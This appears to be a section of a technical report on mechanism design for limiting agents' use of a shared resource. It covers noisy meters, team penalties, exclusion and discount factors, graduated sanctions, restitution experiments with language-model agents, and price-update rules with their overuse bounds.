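Suppose the designer can read every agent's meter each round, but the readings are normally distributed around true use with a standard deviation of 1 unit. To allow for error, the designer fines an agent only when its reading is above 12. An agent that uses exactly 10 units is still fined in 2.3% of rounds.

A little more use brings the agent more benefit and also a higher chance of a fine. It stops where the two balance:

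20 − x = F × φ(12 − x),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At x = 10, the left side is 10 and φ(2) is 0.054, so the fine has to be about 185. Wrongful fines then cost a compliant agent about 4.2 a round. With a perfect meter, a fine of 50 would have been enough, and compliant agents would have paid nothing.

Most of the increase in the fine from 50 to 185 is needed to cut each agent's use by less than one unit. At a fine of 50, an agent settles at about 10.8 units, because the chance of being fined rises steeply as its use nears the cut-off. Ten agents then use about 108 units, which may be acceptable for a budget with some slack, but not for a server that fails at 100.

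The designer can also move the cut-off. For each cut-off, the table shows the fine that holds an agent at 10 units.

| Readings fined | Compliant agent wrongly fined | Agent using 12 escapes | Fine needed | Average cost of compliance per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 11.5 | 6.7% | 31% | 77 | 5.2 |
| Above 12 | 2.3% | 50% | 185 | 4.2 |
| Above 12.5 | 0.6% | 69% | 571 | 3.5 |
| Above 13 | 0.13% | 84% | 2,256 | 3.0 |

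With a higher cut-off, fewer compliant agents are fined but more offenders escape, so the fine has to grow. Compliant agents lose less on average, but each wrongful fine is larger. At a cut-off of 13, a compliant agent is wrongly fined about once in 740 rounds and loses 15 rounds' worth of benefit each time, which brings back the problems of rare, large fines.

With a cut-off as low as 11, the equation gives a fine of only 41, so an agent would do better to use 20 units and pay the fine every round.

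Better evidence improves both sides of the trade-off. If the designer averages four readings and their errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.5. A cut-off of 11 on the average then gives the same 2.3% rate of wrongful fines. The fine has to be 370, but the designer can impose it only once every four rounds, so a compliant agent loses an average of 2.1 a round to wrongful fines, half as much as before. Waiting four rounds for evidence does no harm for most budgets, but it makes averaging useless for enforcing a capacity.

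Metering errors do much less damage to a charge on every unit than to a penalty with a cut-off. An agent that uses 10 units may be charged 90 in one round and 110 in another, but if the errors average zero, each further unit still costs it 10 on average, so it still chooses 10 units. The rate still has to be exactly right, but the schedule needs no cut-off, which is a considerable advantage where meters are poor.

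### When only the total is visible

Sometimes the designer can measure total use accurately but cannot tell how much each agent used. Holmström studied this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), where team members choose how hard to work and only their joint output is visible. His central result was that no payment scheme can both give every member the right incentive and pay out exactly what the team produces.

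The same argument applies to penalties. Let agent i pay Tᵢ(X) when total use is X. Each agent will stop at 10 units only if it expects its own payment to rise by 10 for each extra unit of total use, which means the ten payments together rise by 100. If the designer has to return everything it collects, the payments must add up to zero at every X, so their total cannot rise. A designer that sees individual use can avoid this conflict by dividing each agent's payment among the other nine, but a designer that sees only total use does not know whose payment to divide.

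Holmström's solution was to let money leave the group. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, pointed out that this achieves the best outcome when members are indifferent to risk, but not always when they dislike it. Among schemes that keep all the money in the group, he found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when output is low, was the most widely effective.

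*Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985; journal version 1988) applied Holmström's idea to rivers. Many farms drain into the same water, the weather affects how much pollution reaches it, and watching every farm would cost too much. Under Segerson's *ambient charge*, each farm pays a rate t for every unit by which total pollution exceeds a target, and receives t for every unit below it. The regulator can add a fixed penalty k whenever pollution exceeds the target, or use k alone. Every farm faces the full rate, so its incentive is not diluted. Segerson saw no reason why a regulator's payments had to balance.

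The scheme lets farmers cut pollution in whatever way is cheapest for them, and the regulator only has to test the water. But the regulator still needs to know a lot to set t and k, including what abatement costs and how each farm affects the river. Farmers may also have to pay when a storm they can't control raises pollution in the river.

Innocent agents can also pay heavily for someone else's overuse. In the running example, suppose every agent must pay 10 for each unit of total overuse, and one agent ignores the charge and uses 20. The other nine stay at 10, because by cutting a unit each would save 10 in charges but lose slightly more than 10 in benefit. Total use is 110, which is 10 over the limit, so each of the nine pays 100 out of a benefit of 150. If the designer can collect the charge from the offender, it also pays 100 and keeps 100, twice the 50 left to each agent that complied.

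Raising the charge to 20 is still unfair to the nine, because they would now rather make room for the offender than pay. If they cut their use to 8.9 units each, the total returns to 100, nobody pays anything, and the offender keeps its full 200.

Rewards for use below the target create the opposite danger. At a rate of 10, each of the ten agents receives 10 for every unit by which total use falls below the target, so the designer pays out 100 per unit. If the agents could agree to use nothing, each would collect 1,000 a round from the designer, far more than the 150 it gets at its quota. Segerson acknowledged that total subsidies could far exceed the benefit of lower pollution. A designer can avoid these subsidies by charging only for overuse.

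The fixed penalty also avoids subsidies, but when the meter is noisy, agents that comply lose a lot to wrongful penalties. Suppose a meter on the total has a standard deviation of 5, and every agent loses k when the reading exceeds 110. To hold each agent at 10 units, k must be about 926. Each agent then loses an average of 21 a round to wrongful penalties, five times as much as with the individual meters.

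Laboratory groups respond to these charges better than earlier work had suggested. Nalbantian and Schotter had concluded that groups needed costly monitoring or competition between teams to reduce moral hazard. Spraggon (1998), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, based an experiment on theirs and tested four contracts, some following Holmström, with several equilibria, and others following Segerson, with only one. He found that a well-designed contract could reduce moral hazard for the group as a whole without monitoring or competition.

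The thesis *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups* reports that some of these contracts brought groups to the target even though members' choices departed significantly from the Nash equilibrium. It attributes the departures to a preference for equity and to mistakes. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* reports six sessions that used lump-sum or proportional fines and bonuses with participants who differed from one another. Groups could again reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. Spraggon also found that giving participants less information lowered efficiency without significantly changing the group total.

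A designer that sees only total use therefore cannot detect a poor allocation when the total is right, such as the unequal splits that a high penalty on total use allows.

### Late readings

GitLab, which sells a platform for software development, charges credits for using its AI agents. GitLab (2026) announced in April that customers could set a hard monthly cap on the extra credits they buy on demand. When a subscription reaches its cap, every user on it loses access to the agents until the next month. This penalises total use, so one or two heavy users can shut out everyone else. GitLab therefore also offers a cap for each user, which pauses only the user who reaches it.

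GitLab updates usage data periodically, so use can pass the subscription cap before enforcement takes effect. GitLab expects the excess to be small, but the same announcement describes a customer whose head of engineering can tell the finance department that spending "will never exceed the approved amount". That is not strictly true, because spending can exceed the approved amount by whatever the agents use between two updates.

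The size of the possible excess is the highest rate of use multiplied by the delay. Ten unrestrained agents use 200 units a round, so if readings arrive every four rounds, as many as 800 units can slip past a cap. A designer that needs a firm ceiling has to stop the agents 800 units early, and wastes capacity whenever they were about to slow down. For a monthly budget of many thousands of units, that may not matter much. For a capacity of 100 a round, the server has failed before the first reading arrives. (Delay can also make a changing charge unstable.)

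### Who monitors and who pays

Agents often see more of one another's behaviour than the designer does, so they could monitor each other, but monitoring lowers the payoff of whoever does it, and each agent would prefer someone else to do it. In the version of the example with shared damage, one agent that uses 20 units while the rest comply lowers the combined payoff of the other nine by 90. Suppose one of the nine could stop the offender by giving up 15. The nine would gain as a group, but each loses only 10 by doing nothing, which is less than the 15 it would give up, so nobody acts.

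*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes an irrigation model, developed by Ostrom and Weissing, in which farmers can steal water and monitor one another. The model has many equilibria, and in some of them monitoring is useless or even harmful. Theft stays under control only when the reward for catching a thief is large enough to make monitoring worthwhile. In the example above, any reward greater than 5 would be enough, but rewards also tempt agents to report innocent rivals.

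People in experiments have the opposite problem, at least when they cannot talk. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared communication alone, sanctions alone, and both together. Ostrom's later chapter on this line of experiments describes how eight participants divided their tokens in each round between a shared resource and an investment with a fixed return. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the resource. At the Nash equilibrium, it put in 64 and earned 39% of the maximum.

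In the sanctioning experiments, participants played ten rounds and then received new instructions. They could see how much each of the others, identified only by a computer number, had invested, and could pay a fee to fine any of them. The table gives average net yields as a percentage of the maximum for groups whose members had 25 tokens each.

| What participants could do | Yield before fees and fines | Yield after fees and fines |
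|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor sanction | 21% | – |
| Sanction only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Talk once, with sanctions imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt sanctions | 93% | 90% |

Sanctions alone improved the use of the resource but left the group poorer than it would have been without them. Participants punished far more than theory predicts. They mostly fined heavy users, but they also seem to have retaliated against people they suspected of fining them. The group's loss was partly due to the experimenters keeping the fines. If the group had got them back, it would have lost only the fees.

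Talking made the difference, and it did more than spread information. Ostrom cites an experiment by Moir in which participants who learned the best joint strategy from the experimenter, instead of from one another, changed their behaviour for only one round. In the groups that voted for sanctions, only 4% of decisions broke the agreement, so there was little to punish. But those groups chose their own sanctions and may have been more cooperative to begin with. A designer who imposes peer sanctions on agents that have no means of reaching an agreement should expect results closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

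Random variation in behaviour can also keep simulated agents punishing one another. Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2023), in *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, started with 100 agents that ate from a shared stock. Each could observe what the ten agents before it had taken. It punished any that took more than it tolerated, and suffered a tenth of the damage it inflicted. When agents behaved consistently, they converged on similar habits, punishment died down, and populations grew into the thousands. When the researchers added random noise to how much agents ate, what they tolerated and how harshly they punished, most populations stayed at around 20 despite plentiful food, because the agents kept draining one another's energy. The published simulations contained a coding error in how offspring mutate, but the researchers later reran them and report that nearly all the results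 held.

A designer of software agents can assign punishment to a particular agent. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a programming language so that agents can reason about rules and sanctions separately. In its example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and has no emergency, she owes a fine, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to collect it. If Bob does not collect it, he is removed from the system. This threat gives Bob a reason not to leave the work to others, but someone still has to check that he collects the fine.

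Someone also has to pay for the monitoring. Becker showed that when the designer catches every offender, the best fine covers the cost of catching one more offender as well as the harm done. But fines are an unreliable source of income, because a penalty that deters everyone raises nothing. Inspecting each agent with probability 0.2 costs 10 a round, which a flat fee of 1 per agent would cover whether or not anyone breaks the rule. With a noisy meter and a cut-off of 12, ten compliant agents pay 42 a round in wrongful fines, so a monitor funded by fines would have little reason to repair the meter.

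With limited money, the designer may be able to deter one offender but not ten. Suppose it can impose expected penalties totalling 60 a round, and each agent gains 50 from overusing the resource. If nine agents already comply, the tenth would face the full 60 for overuse, so it complies too. If all ten overuse the resource and the designer treats them equally, each faces an expected penalty of only 6 and continues to overuse it.

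Johnson (2015), in *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment*, proposes ordering the agents and holding an offender at fault only if the agent just before it complies. In the running example, the first agent faces the full 60 and complies. The threat then passes to the second agent, and continues in order until all ten comply. In simulations with 200 players, this rule achieved full cooperation at much lower levels of punishment than equal treatment did. Targeting groups of ten worked over a still wider range of conditions. Both rules still worked well when Johnson put a quarter of the players in the wrong order. However, they require the designer to let most offenders off at first, which may be hard to defend to the first agent.

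## Repeat offences: escalation, exclusion and restitution

When the designer catches only one offence in five, the fine needed to deter overuse is more than an agent earns in a round, so the agent may be unable to pay it. Exclusion avoids this problem because an excluded agent loses future benefits.

### Exclusion and the discount factor

How strongly the loss of future benefits deters an agent depends on its *discount factor*, δ, the weight it gives to a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 150 is worth 135 if it is one round away and 121.5 if it is two rounds away.

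Suppose the designer detects overuse with probability 0.2 and excludes the offender for the next k rounds. A round of overuse gains the agent 50, and each excluded round costs it the 150 it would have earned by complying. Exclusion deters overuse if

0.2 × 150 × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 50.

At δ = 0.9, the agent's expected loss is 27 from one round of exclusion and 51.3 from two, so two rounds are enough. At δ = 0.5, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1, so the expected loss never exceeds 30 and even permanent exclusion is not enough. No length of exclusion works unless the discount factor is at least 0.625.

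| Discount factor | Expected loss from 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | Permanent exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 35.7 | 53.2 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 51.3 | 92.9 | 270 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 59.1 | 117 | 2,970 |

Delaying exclusion weakens the threat further. If a two-round exclusion starts one round late, the expected loss at δ = 0.9 falls from 51.3 to 46.2, and the designer has to add a third round of exclusion.

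The developer of a reinforcement learner chooses its discount factor for training, often without considering penalties, and the designer of the penalty may not know its value. The discount factor usually applies to each step, and a round may contain many steps. With 100 steps in a round, a discount factor of 0.99 per step becomes 0.37 per round, so no exclusion would deter that agent. If training episodes end before the exclusion starts, the agent never learns that overuse leads to exclusion.

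Exclusion can fail to deter a no-regret learner because the usual definition of regret compares actions within each round and leaves out how one round's action affects the next. During exclusion, every action earns nothing. In all other rounds, using 20 units earns 50 more than using 10. Using 20 units is therefore the best single action in hindsight, and the learner moves towards it however often the designer excludes the learner. A fine in the same round as the offence avoids this problem because it lowers the recorded payoff of the offending action.

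A designer cannot look up a discount factor for a running language-model agent, and so has to test whether the threat of later exclusion changes what the agent does.

Exclusion also wastes benefits, whereas a fine transfers money to someone else. If an excluded agent's 10 units stand idle, the total benefit falls by 150 a round. If the other nine agents share those units, it falls by only 55.6. A designer who excludes offenders should therefore reallocate their units.

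### Punishing everyone when nobody cheated

Exclusion requires the designer to know who overused the resource. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a group can enforce restraint without knowing this. It studies a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price can fall because a firm cheated or because demand was weak.

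Under a *trigger strategy*, if the price falls below a set level, every firm produces at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods and then returns to the agreement. If the punishment is long enough, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms may know this, but they still have to carry out the punishment, because if they excused low prices, cheating would go unpunished too.

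A designer that sees only total use can do something similar by closing the resource to everyone after a high reading. Suppose readings of the total have a standard deviation of 5 and the designer closes the resource whenever a reading exceeds 110. To keep to 10 units, each agent has to stand to lose about 926 from a closure, the same as the fixed penalty for that meter. At δ = 0.9, the closure has to last 16 rounds. Even if everyone complies, the reading exceeds 110 about once in every 44 open rounds, so the resource is closed 27% of the time.

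With a five-round closure, total use rises to about 102, which triggers more closures, and the resource is still closed a fifth of the time. A better meter helps more than shorter closures do. With a meter standard deviation of 2.5 and a trigger of 105, five-round closures are enough to hold agents at 10 units, and the resource is closed about 10% of the time.

Simple learning algorithms can discover punishments like these for themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing algorithms compete repeatedly using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, by punishing deviations for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation.

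*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), by the same researchers, adapts Green and Porter's setting. The algorithms learned to respond to both deviations and weak demand with price wars that began harshly and then faded. The 2021 journal version adds the condition that the algorithms have enough time to finish learning. Collusion hurts customers, but a cartel's restraint has the same structure as restraint in a commons. The results therefore suggest that learners can respond to delayed punishments, at least when their discount factor is high enough.

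### Light penalties for first offences

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) set out eight principles that she found in long-lasting institutions for shared resources. One is *graduated sanctions*, under which the penalty depends on the seriousness and context of the violation. Ostrom found that the first penalties in these systems were surprisingly light, but people who kept breaking the rules could face heavier ones.

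This evidence comes from institutions that survived, so it cannot show how much light first penalties contributed to their success. A small fine in a village may also work mainly because the neighbours hear about it. A software agent with no reputation to protect may pay the same small fine and keep overusing the resource.

A better argument for light first penalties applies when detection makes mistakes. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) lists wrongly identifying cooperators and defaulters among the errors that can make an institution fail. Suppose one agent in 20 always overuses the resource and the rest comply. The inspector flags an overuser with probability 0.2 and a compliant agent with probability 0.01. About half the agents flagged in a round are then compliant. If the inspector flags the same agent two rounds running, the chance that it is compliant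 falls below 5%. The designer can wait for that second flag before imposing a penalty severe enough to ruin an agent.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives a simple escalation rule in which the penalty for a new offence is λk, where k is the number of the agent's past offences and λ measures severity. Harré applies it to a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting saves a player one year in jail. Once λk exceeds one year, the player does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

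In the running example, suppose λ is 50 and the count includes only detected offences. The first detected offence carries no fine, the second costs 50, the third 100, and so on. At a detection probability of 0.2, the expected fine reaches the gain of 50 per round only after five detections. By then, an agent will have overused the resource for 25 rounds on average, gaining 1,250 and paying 500 in fines, so the rule eventually stops the agent, but only after a net gain of 750.

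A clean record is worth keeping only if the agent may need it later, for example because it expects an urgent job or fears a wrongful penalty. Otherwise, the agent gains nothing by saving its lightly penalised first offences and may as well commit them at once. Harré expects forward-looking agents to avoid building up a record even when the first penalties are light, but that does not follow here.

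Harré also suggests letting the offence count decay, which is close to essential when the inspector is noisy. A compliant agent that the inspector wrongly flags once in 100 rounds would have ten offences on its record after 1,000 rounds, and its next wrongful fine would be 500. If the designer erases each offence after 50 rounds, a compliant agent has half an offence on its record on average, while an agent that overuses every round has ten. However, erasing offences also lets deliberate offenders return to low fines once their earlier offences are erased.

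Light first penalties fail when agents can offend once and leave. Under the rule above, an agent that registers under a new name after each detection never pays anything and gains 50 in every round. The designer could take a deposit of 250 from each new agent and keep it after the first detected offence. This would remove the gain, but the first penalty would no longer be light. Graduated sanctions therefore suit a stable group whose members need continued access and cannot easily change identity. (Even there, an agent may build up a good record in order to exploit it later.)

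### Spreading a penalty over several rounds

A designer can also spread a penalty over several rounds without excluding the offender. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) proposes a supervisor for multi-agent systems that does this. When its detector raises an alarm, the supervisor estimates how responsible each agent was, then reduces the reward of the most responsible agents by up to λ per round for H rounds.

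Alqithami's theorem requires the size of the penalty times its duration to exceed the largest gain, g, that an offender can make:

λ × H > g.

By the theorem, the long-run share of rounds with a violation is then supposed to be at most αH/(λH − g), where α is the false-alarm rate the designer accepts. With g = 50, H = 25 and α = 0.05, a penalty of λ = 2.5 per round would cap violations at 10% of rounds.

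Even this limit is doubtful, because an agent that overuses the resource in all 25 rounds gains 50 and loses 2.5 to the penalty each time, so it has no reason to stop. The proof sketch assumes that an offender loses overall during the penalty period, which requires λ itself to exceed g. The penalty's size times its duration is the right test for an agent that offends once and then complies, but if the agent can keep offending during the penalty period, the penalty in each round has to exceed that round's gain.

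The formula also leaves out missed violations. The guaranteed share of violations falls to zero as α does, even though a detector that never raises an alarm doesn't deter anyone.

In Alqithami's simulations, penalties alone did not reduce violations. Groups of ten learning agents repeatedly requested shares of a limited resource, and a request that was too greedy counted as a violation. The violation measure was 0.52 both without a supervisor and with one that only reduced rewards. It fell to 0.41 when the supervisor could also "patch" an offender's policy to block forbidden actions, and patching without penalties worked equally well. With 50 and 100 agents, patching again accounted for nearly all the improvement.

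Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to achieve global goals. The comparison is evidence against this, because patching is closer to a hard stop than to a penalty. A simple cap on requests eliminated violations, as it must by design.

### Punishing in plenty or in scarcity

When a resource varies over time, the designer can punish overuse while the resource is plentiful or wait until it becomes scarce. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) compares the two policies. In the model, members of a very large population meet in pairs and choose to cooperate, which helps the resource recover, or to defect, which depletes it. Without a fine, defecting always has the higher payoff, and choices with higher payoffs spread through the population. The state of the resource, n, runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (plentiful).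 The fine for defecting is r × n if the designer punishes in plenty and r × (1 − n) if it punishes in scarcity, where r is the maximum fine.

If the designer punishes when the resource is plentiful and r exceeds the gain from defecting against a cooperator, full cooperation with a plentiful resource becomes stable, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. But universal defection with an exhausted resource is also stable, however large r is, because the fine disappears along with the resource. In one example, a population that started with 90% cooperators and n = 0.7 reached full cooperation, while one that started with 35% cooperators and n = 0.3 collapsed. Cao and colleagues note that only very favourable starting points lead to full cooperation.

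If the designer punishes in scarcity, full cooperation is never stable. The fine disappears as the resource recovers, agents start defecting again, and the resource declines until the fine returns. What happens next depends on the payoffs and on r:

- With a low r, everyone defects and the resource runs out. In some cases, a slightly higher r keeps part of the population cooperating, but the resource still runs out.
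- With a higher r, the system may settle at a point where some agents cooperate and some of the resource survives.
- For other payoffs, cooperation and the resource rise and fall indefinitely. At a critical value of r (a *Hopf bifurcation*), the settled point loses its stability and the system circles around it. Elsewhere the swings grow, taking the system ever closer to its extremes (a *heteroclinic cycle*).

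Cao and colleagues conclude that designers should punish early, while the resource is still plentiful, but their formulas support this less strongly than the paper suggests. In one of their examples of punishment in scarcity, with r = 1.5, the resource settles at only about 0.11. With the same payoffs and r = 5, their formula gives about 0.72, with five-sixths of the population cooperating. Collapse is also no longer stable in that case, whereas punishment in plenty never removes the danger of collapse.

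The designer could also charge the same fine in every state, an option the paper does not consider. If that fine exceeds the largest gain from defecting in any state, cooperating always has the higher payoff, so cooperation and the resource recover from any starting point that includes some of each. Punishing only part of the time makes sense mainly when monitoring or enforcement is expensive.

There is still a good reason to act early. In this model, a nearly exhausted resource can recover fully once enough agents cooperate, but a real fish stock may not. The model also assumes that r is fixed and that fines take effect immediately. If fines took effect later, waiting for scarcity would be more dangerous.

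### Returning the catch

Unlike these penalties, *restitution* repairs the damage from an offence by making the offender return what it took. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested it on language-model agents that shared a simulated fishery. Such agents often cooperate when all of them are well-disposed. Adding one greedy outsider made cooperation collapse, and the fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds.

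Social pressure generally failed to prevent the collapse. Outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models when a majority of agents could vote to return an agent's catch to the pool immediately. Ejecting the outsider and delaying the return of its catch were both less effective.

The stock model from the start of the report suggests why. The stock is 500 and regrows by 100 a round. Nine agents take 10 units each, and an outsider takes 200. The stock falls to 310, where it regrows by only 86. Ejecting the outsider at this point is too late, because the nine compliant agents still take 90 a round and the stock keeps shrinking. Restitution protects the stock even if the outsider never learns to take less, because returning its catch at once brings the stock to 510 and the nine can carry on as before.

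Restitution is a weaker deterrent. In the running example, if the detection probability is 0.2, an agent that has to return its whole catch when detected loses an expected 40, less than the 50 it gains by overusing. Restitution alone deters overuse only if the designer detects at least one offence in four; below that rate, the designer has to add another penalty. Majority voting also fails if most agents are greedy, because they could confiscate the compliant agents' catch.

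Restitution is also impossible for some resources. An agent can return unsold fish or unused credits, but not an hour of server time it has already used. The designer could deduct that hour from the agent's future allowance, which would keep total use within a budget but would not undo an outage caused by the overuse.

The experiment used eight random seeds, with a reported p < 0.015. The effect appeared in four model families, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Eight runs are enough to detect a large effect in one scenario, but too few to measure its size precisely or rule out occasional failures. Even if the stock had survived in all eight runs of a test, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

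New seeds also leave the wording of the instructions unchanged, and wording can greatly affect results. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, re-examined GovSim, a test in which language-model agents manage a shared resource. Earlier work had reported better results when agents considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Silverio found that most of the improvement came from numerical instructions in the prompt, not from that principle. Before relying on the fishery result, a designer would want to check that it holds under reworded prompts and with outsiders that adapt to the vote.

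The models also differed in how well they could restrain the outsider without the vote. Two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly did so through conversation alone. According to the study, formal enforcement succeeded because it does not depend on agents responding to social pressure. This explanation fits the results, but ejection is also formal enforcement and worked less well, which suggests that restoring the stock quickly matters too.

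## Adjusting the charge from observed use

A designer who does not know the agents' benefits can find the shadow price by trial: set a charge, see how much the agents use, and then raise or lower it. The usual rule for doing this is the *price update*:

next charge = max(0, charge + β × (X − C)).

The *step size*, β, is how far the charge moves for each unit of overuse. The designer only has to observe total use to apply the rule.

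Suppose β is 0.05, the charge starts at zero, and the agents best-respond in every round. They first use 200 units, 100 over the limit, so the charge rises by 5.

| Round | Charge | Total use | Cumulative overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 125 | 175 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 112.5 | 187.5 |
| 10 | 9.98 | 100.2 | 199.8 |

The gap between the charge and the shadow price of 10 halves each round. (With a larger step size, the charge can overshoot and swing back and forth instead.)

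### The bound on cumulative overuse

After each round, the charge has risen by at least β times that round's overuse:

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ ≥ β(Xₜ − C).

Adding this up over T rounds cancels all the charges except the first and the last, which leaves

cumulative overuse ≤ (final charge − first charge)/β.

In the table, the charge rises from 0 to almost 10, so cumulative overuse cannot exceed 10/0.05 = 200.

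To guarantee a limit on overuse in advance, the designer needs a ceiling on the charge. Suppose the agents stay within the limit whenever the charge is 10 or more, and never use more than 200 units in total. The charge can then rise only when it is below 10, and by at most 0.05 × 100 = 5 in a round, so it never goes above 15. Cumulative overuse is therefore at most 300, and average overuse over T rounds is at most 300/T, which is 3 units a round after 100 rounds and 0.3 after 1,000.

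This argument holds as long as a high enough charge curbs the agents' use, even if they behave erratically at low charges. The agents need not reach an equilibrium, and their use need not fall linearly as the charge rises. The designer also does not need to know exactly how high the charge must be. If it knows only that no unit is worth more than 20 to any agent, then use is zero at any charge of 20 or more, the charge stays below 25, and cumulative overuse stays below 500.

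The bound suits a budget but does not protect a capacity or a stock, because underuse offsets overuse in the sum. The fishery from the start of the report holds 500 units and regrows by 100 a round. If the designer starts the charge at zero with β = 0.05, the stock runs out in the eleventh round, even though the charge is by then within 0.01 of its correct level. Starting the charge at 20 avoids this. The agents then use 0, 50, 75 and 87.5 units in the first four rounds and approach 100 from below, so the 200 units of cumulative overuse become 200 units of underuse. Each agent forgoes a total benefit of about 267, less than two rounds' worth, which is a small loss to accept for protecting a stock or a capacity from early overuse.

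The assumption that a high charge curbs use can also fail. If one agent uses 20 units whatever the charge, the charge rises to 11.1 and the other nine use less to compensate. If six agents each use 20 units whatever the charge, their combined 120 units exceed the limit. Even after the other four have stopped using the resource, the charge rises by 1 every round without end, and the bound rises with it.

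A delay is less harmful. If use depends on the charge from four rounds earlier, the charge can keep rising for four more rounds after it passes 10. This raises its ceiling from 15 to 35 and the bound on cumulative overuse from 300 to 700. Average overuse still falls to zero, but from a higher starting point.

### Agents that remember past payoffs

Many learning agents respond to their whole history as well as the current charge. Suppose that over 100 rounds without a charge, an agent earned 50 more per round from using 20 units than from using 10, giving the 20-unit choice a total lead of 5,000. At a charge of 15 per unit, that choice earns 100 less per round than the 10-unit choice, so the lead takes 50 rounds to disappear. No charge is high enough to bring this agent within the limit at once, and the simple ceiling on the charge no longer applies.

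*Resource-Aware Control via Dynamic Pricing for Congestion Game with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche, 2020) proves a bound for agents of this kind. In its model, each agent has a fixed amount of work to spread over several bundles of resources, like a driver choosing among routes made up of road links. Each resource has its own limit. Because each agent's total work is fixed, the charges can only move work from one resource to another.

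The agents use a rule called Hedge. Each keeps a score for every route, and after each round it lowers the score by

γ × (delay on the route + charges on its links),

where γ is the agent's learning rate. It then divides its work among the routes in proportion to the exponential of their scores. A route that has been slow or expensive for a long time therefore gets very little work, but never quite none. The delays that agents observe may contain random errors, provided these average zero.

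The charge on each link follows a price update with a *forgetting term*, α:

next charge = max(0, (1 − α) × charge + β × (load − limit)).

Forgetting reduces every charge by a part of its value each round. Without it, a long period of overuse could push some charges so high that agents would ignore delays when choosing routes.

Each link can set its own charge from its own load, so the system needs no central authority, and agents can join or leave without revealing their preferences. The tradeoff is that the charges are not guaranteed to minimize total delay, and the money collected does not balance.

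The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Delay on each link rises smoothly with load, at a rate that never falls as load grows.
- Some division of the work keeps every link strictly below its limit.
- All agents have the same learning rate γ, the charges use the same step size (β = γ), and α is proportional to γ².
- Everyone knows the number of rounds, n, in advance and sets γ = c/√n for some constant c. The value of γ must also be small enough for the network.

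The proof begins by adding up the price update, as before. Cumulative overuse on a link is now at most

(final charge + α × the sum of earlier charges)/β,

where the extra term accounts for what the charge has forgotten.

The harder step is to show that the charges stay bounded. Tampubolon and colleagues track a quantity that combines two distances: from the agents' current choices to an equilibrium that meets the limits, and from the current charges to that equilibrium's shadow prices. Overuse raises the charges, which in turn reduce use. When β = γ, these two effects cancel exactly in the combined quantity. The remaining terms can only shrink it, apart from errors of order γ² in each round, which come from noise and finite step sizes. The forgetting term stops high charges from enlarging those errors.

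Over n rounds the errors add up to about γ²n, which equals c² when γ = c/√n, so the expected charges stay bounded however long the system runs. Dividing these charges by β = c/√n gives expected cumulative overuse of order √n, or average overuse of order 1/√n. If the number of rounds quadruples, this bound on the average halves, while the simpler bound of 300/T would fall to a quarter of its value.

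The requirement that β equal γ is probably not essential, which matters because a designer rarely knows how fast the agents learn. Weighting the charges' part of the combined quantity by γ/β makes the two effects cancel again, so a constant mismatch should change the size of the bound but not how fast it falls, as long as α is adjusted accordingly.

The simulation results are consistent with this. Ten agents each had 20 units to send across a random network of 15 nodes, along routes of at most ten links, for 1,000 rounds. Every link had a limit of 14, and γ was about 0.003. The researchers tried β equal to γ, ten times γ, and one-tenth of γ. All three values reduced cumulative overuse well below its level without charges. The largest β reduced it most and caused the longest delays, though the differences in delay were small.

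Some charges levelled off above zero, as the theory of shadow prices predicts. A designer should therefore not drop a charge just because the agents have come within the limit.

When the limit was tightened to 11 on every link, overuse was still lower than without charges, but delays rose considerably and some charges rose linearly. Tampubolon and colleagues take this to suggest that no division of the work met all the limits, and they recommend loosening a limit when its charge keeps rising. This is sensible, and watching for charges that keep rising would also reveal the six agents in the running example that ignore the charge.

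They also suggest, without proving it, that cumulative overuse might still grow only as n^(1/4) when the limits are this strict. This cannot be true if the limits are impossible to meet, because every possible division of the work would then break some limit by at least a fixed amount. The average of the agents' choices over time is one such division, so cumulative overuse would grow in proportion to n.

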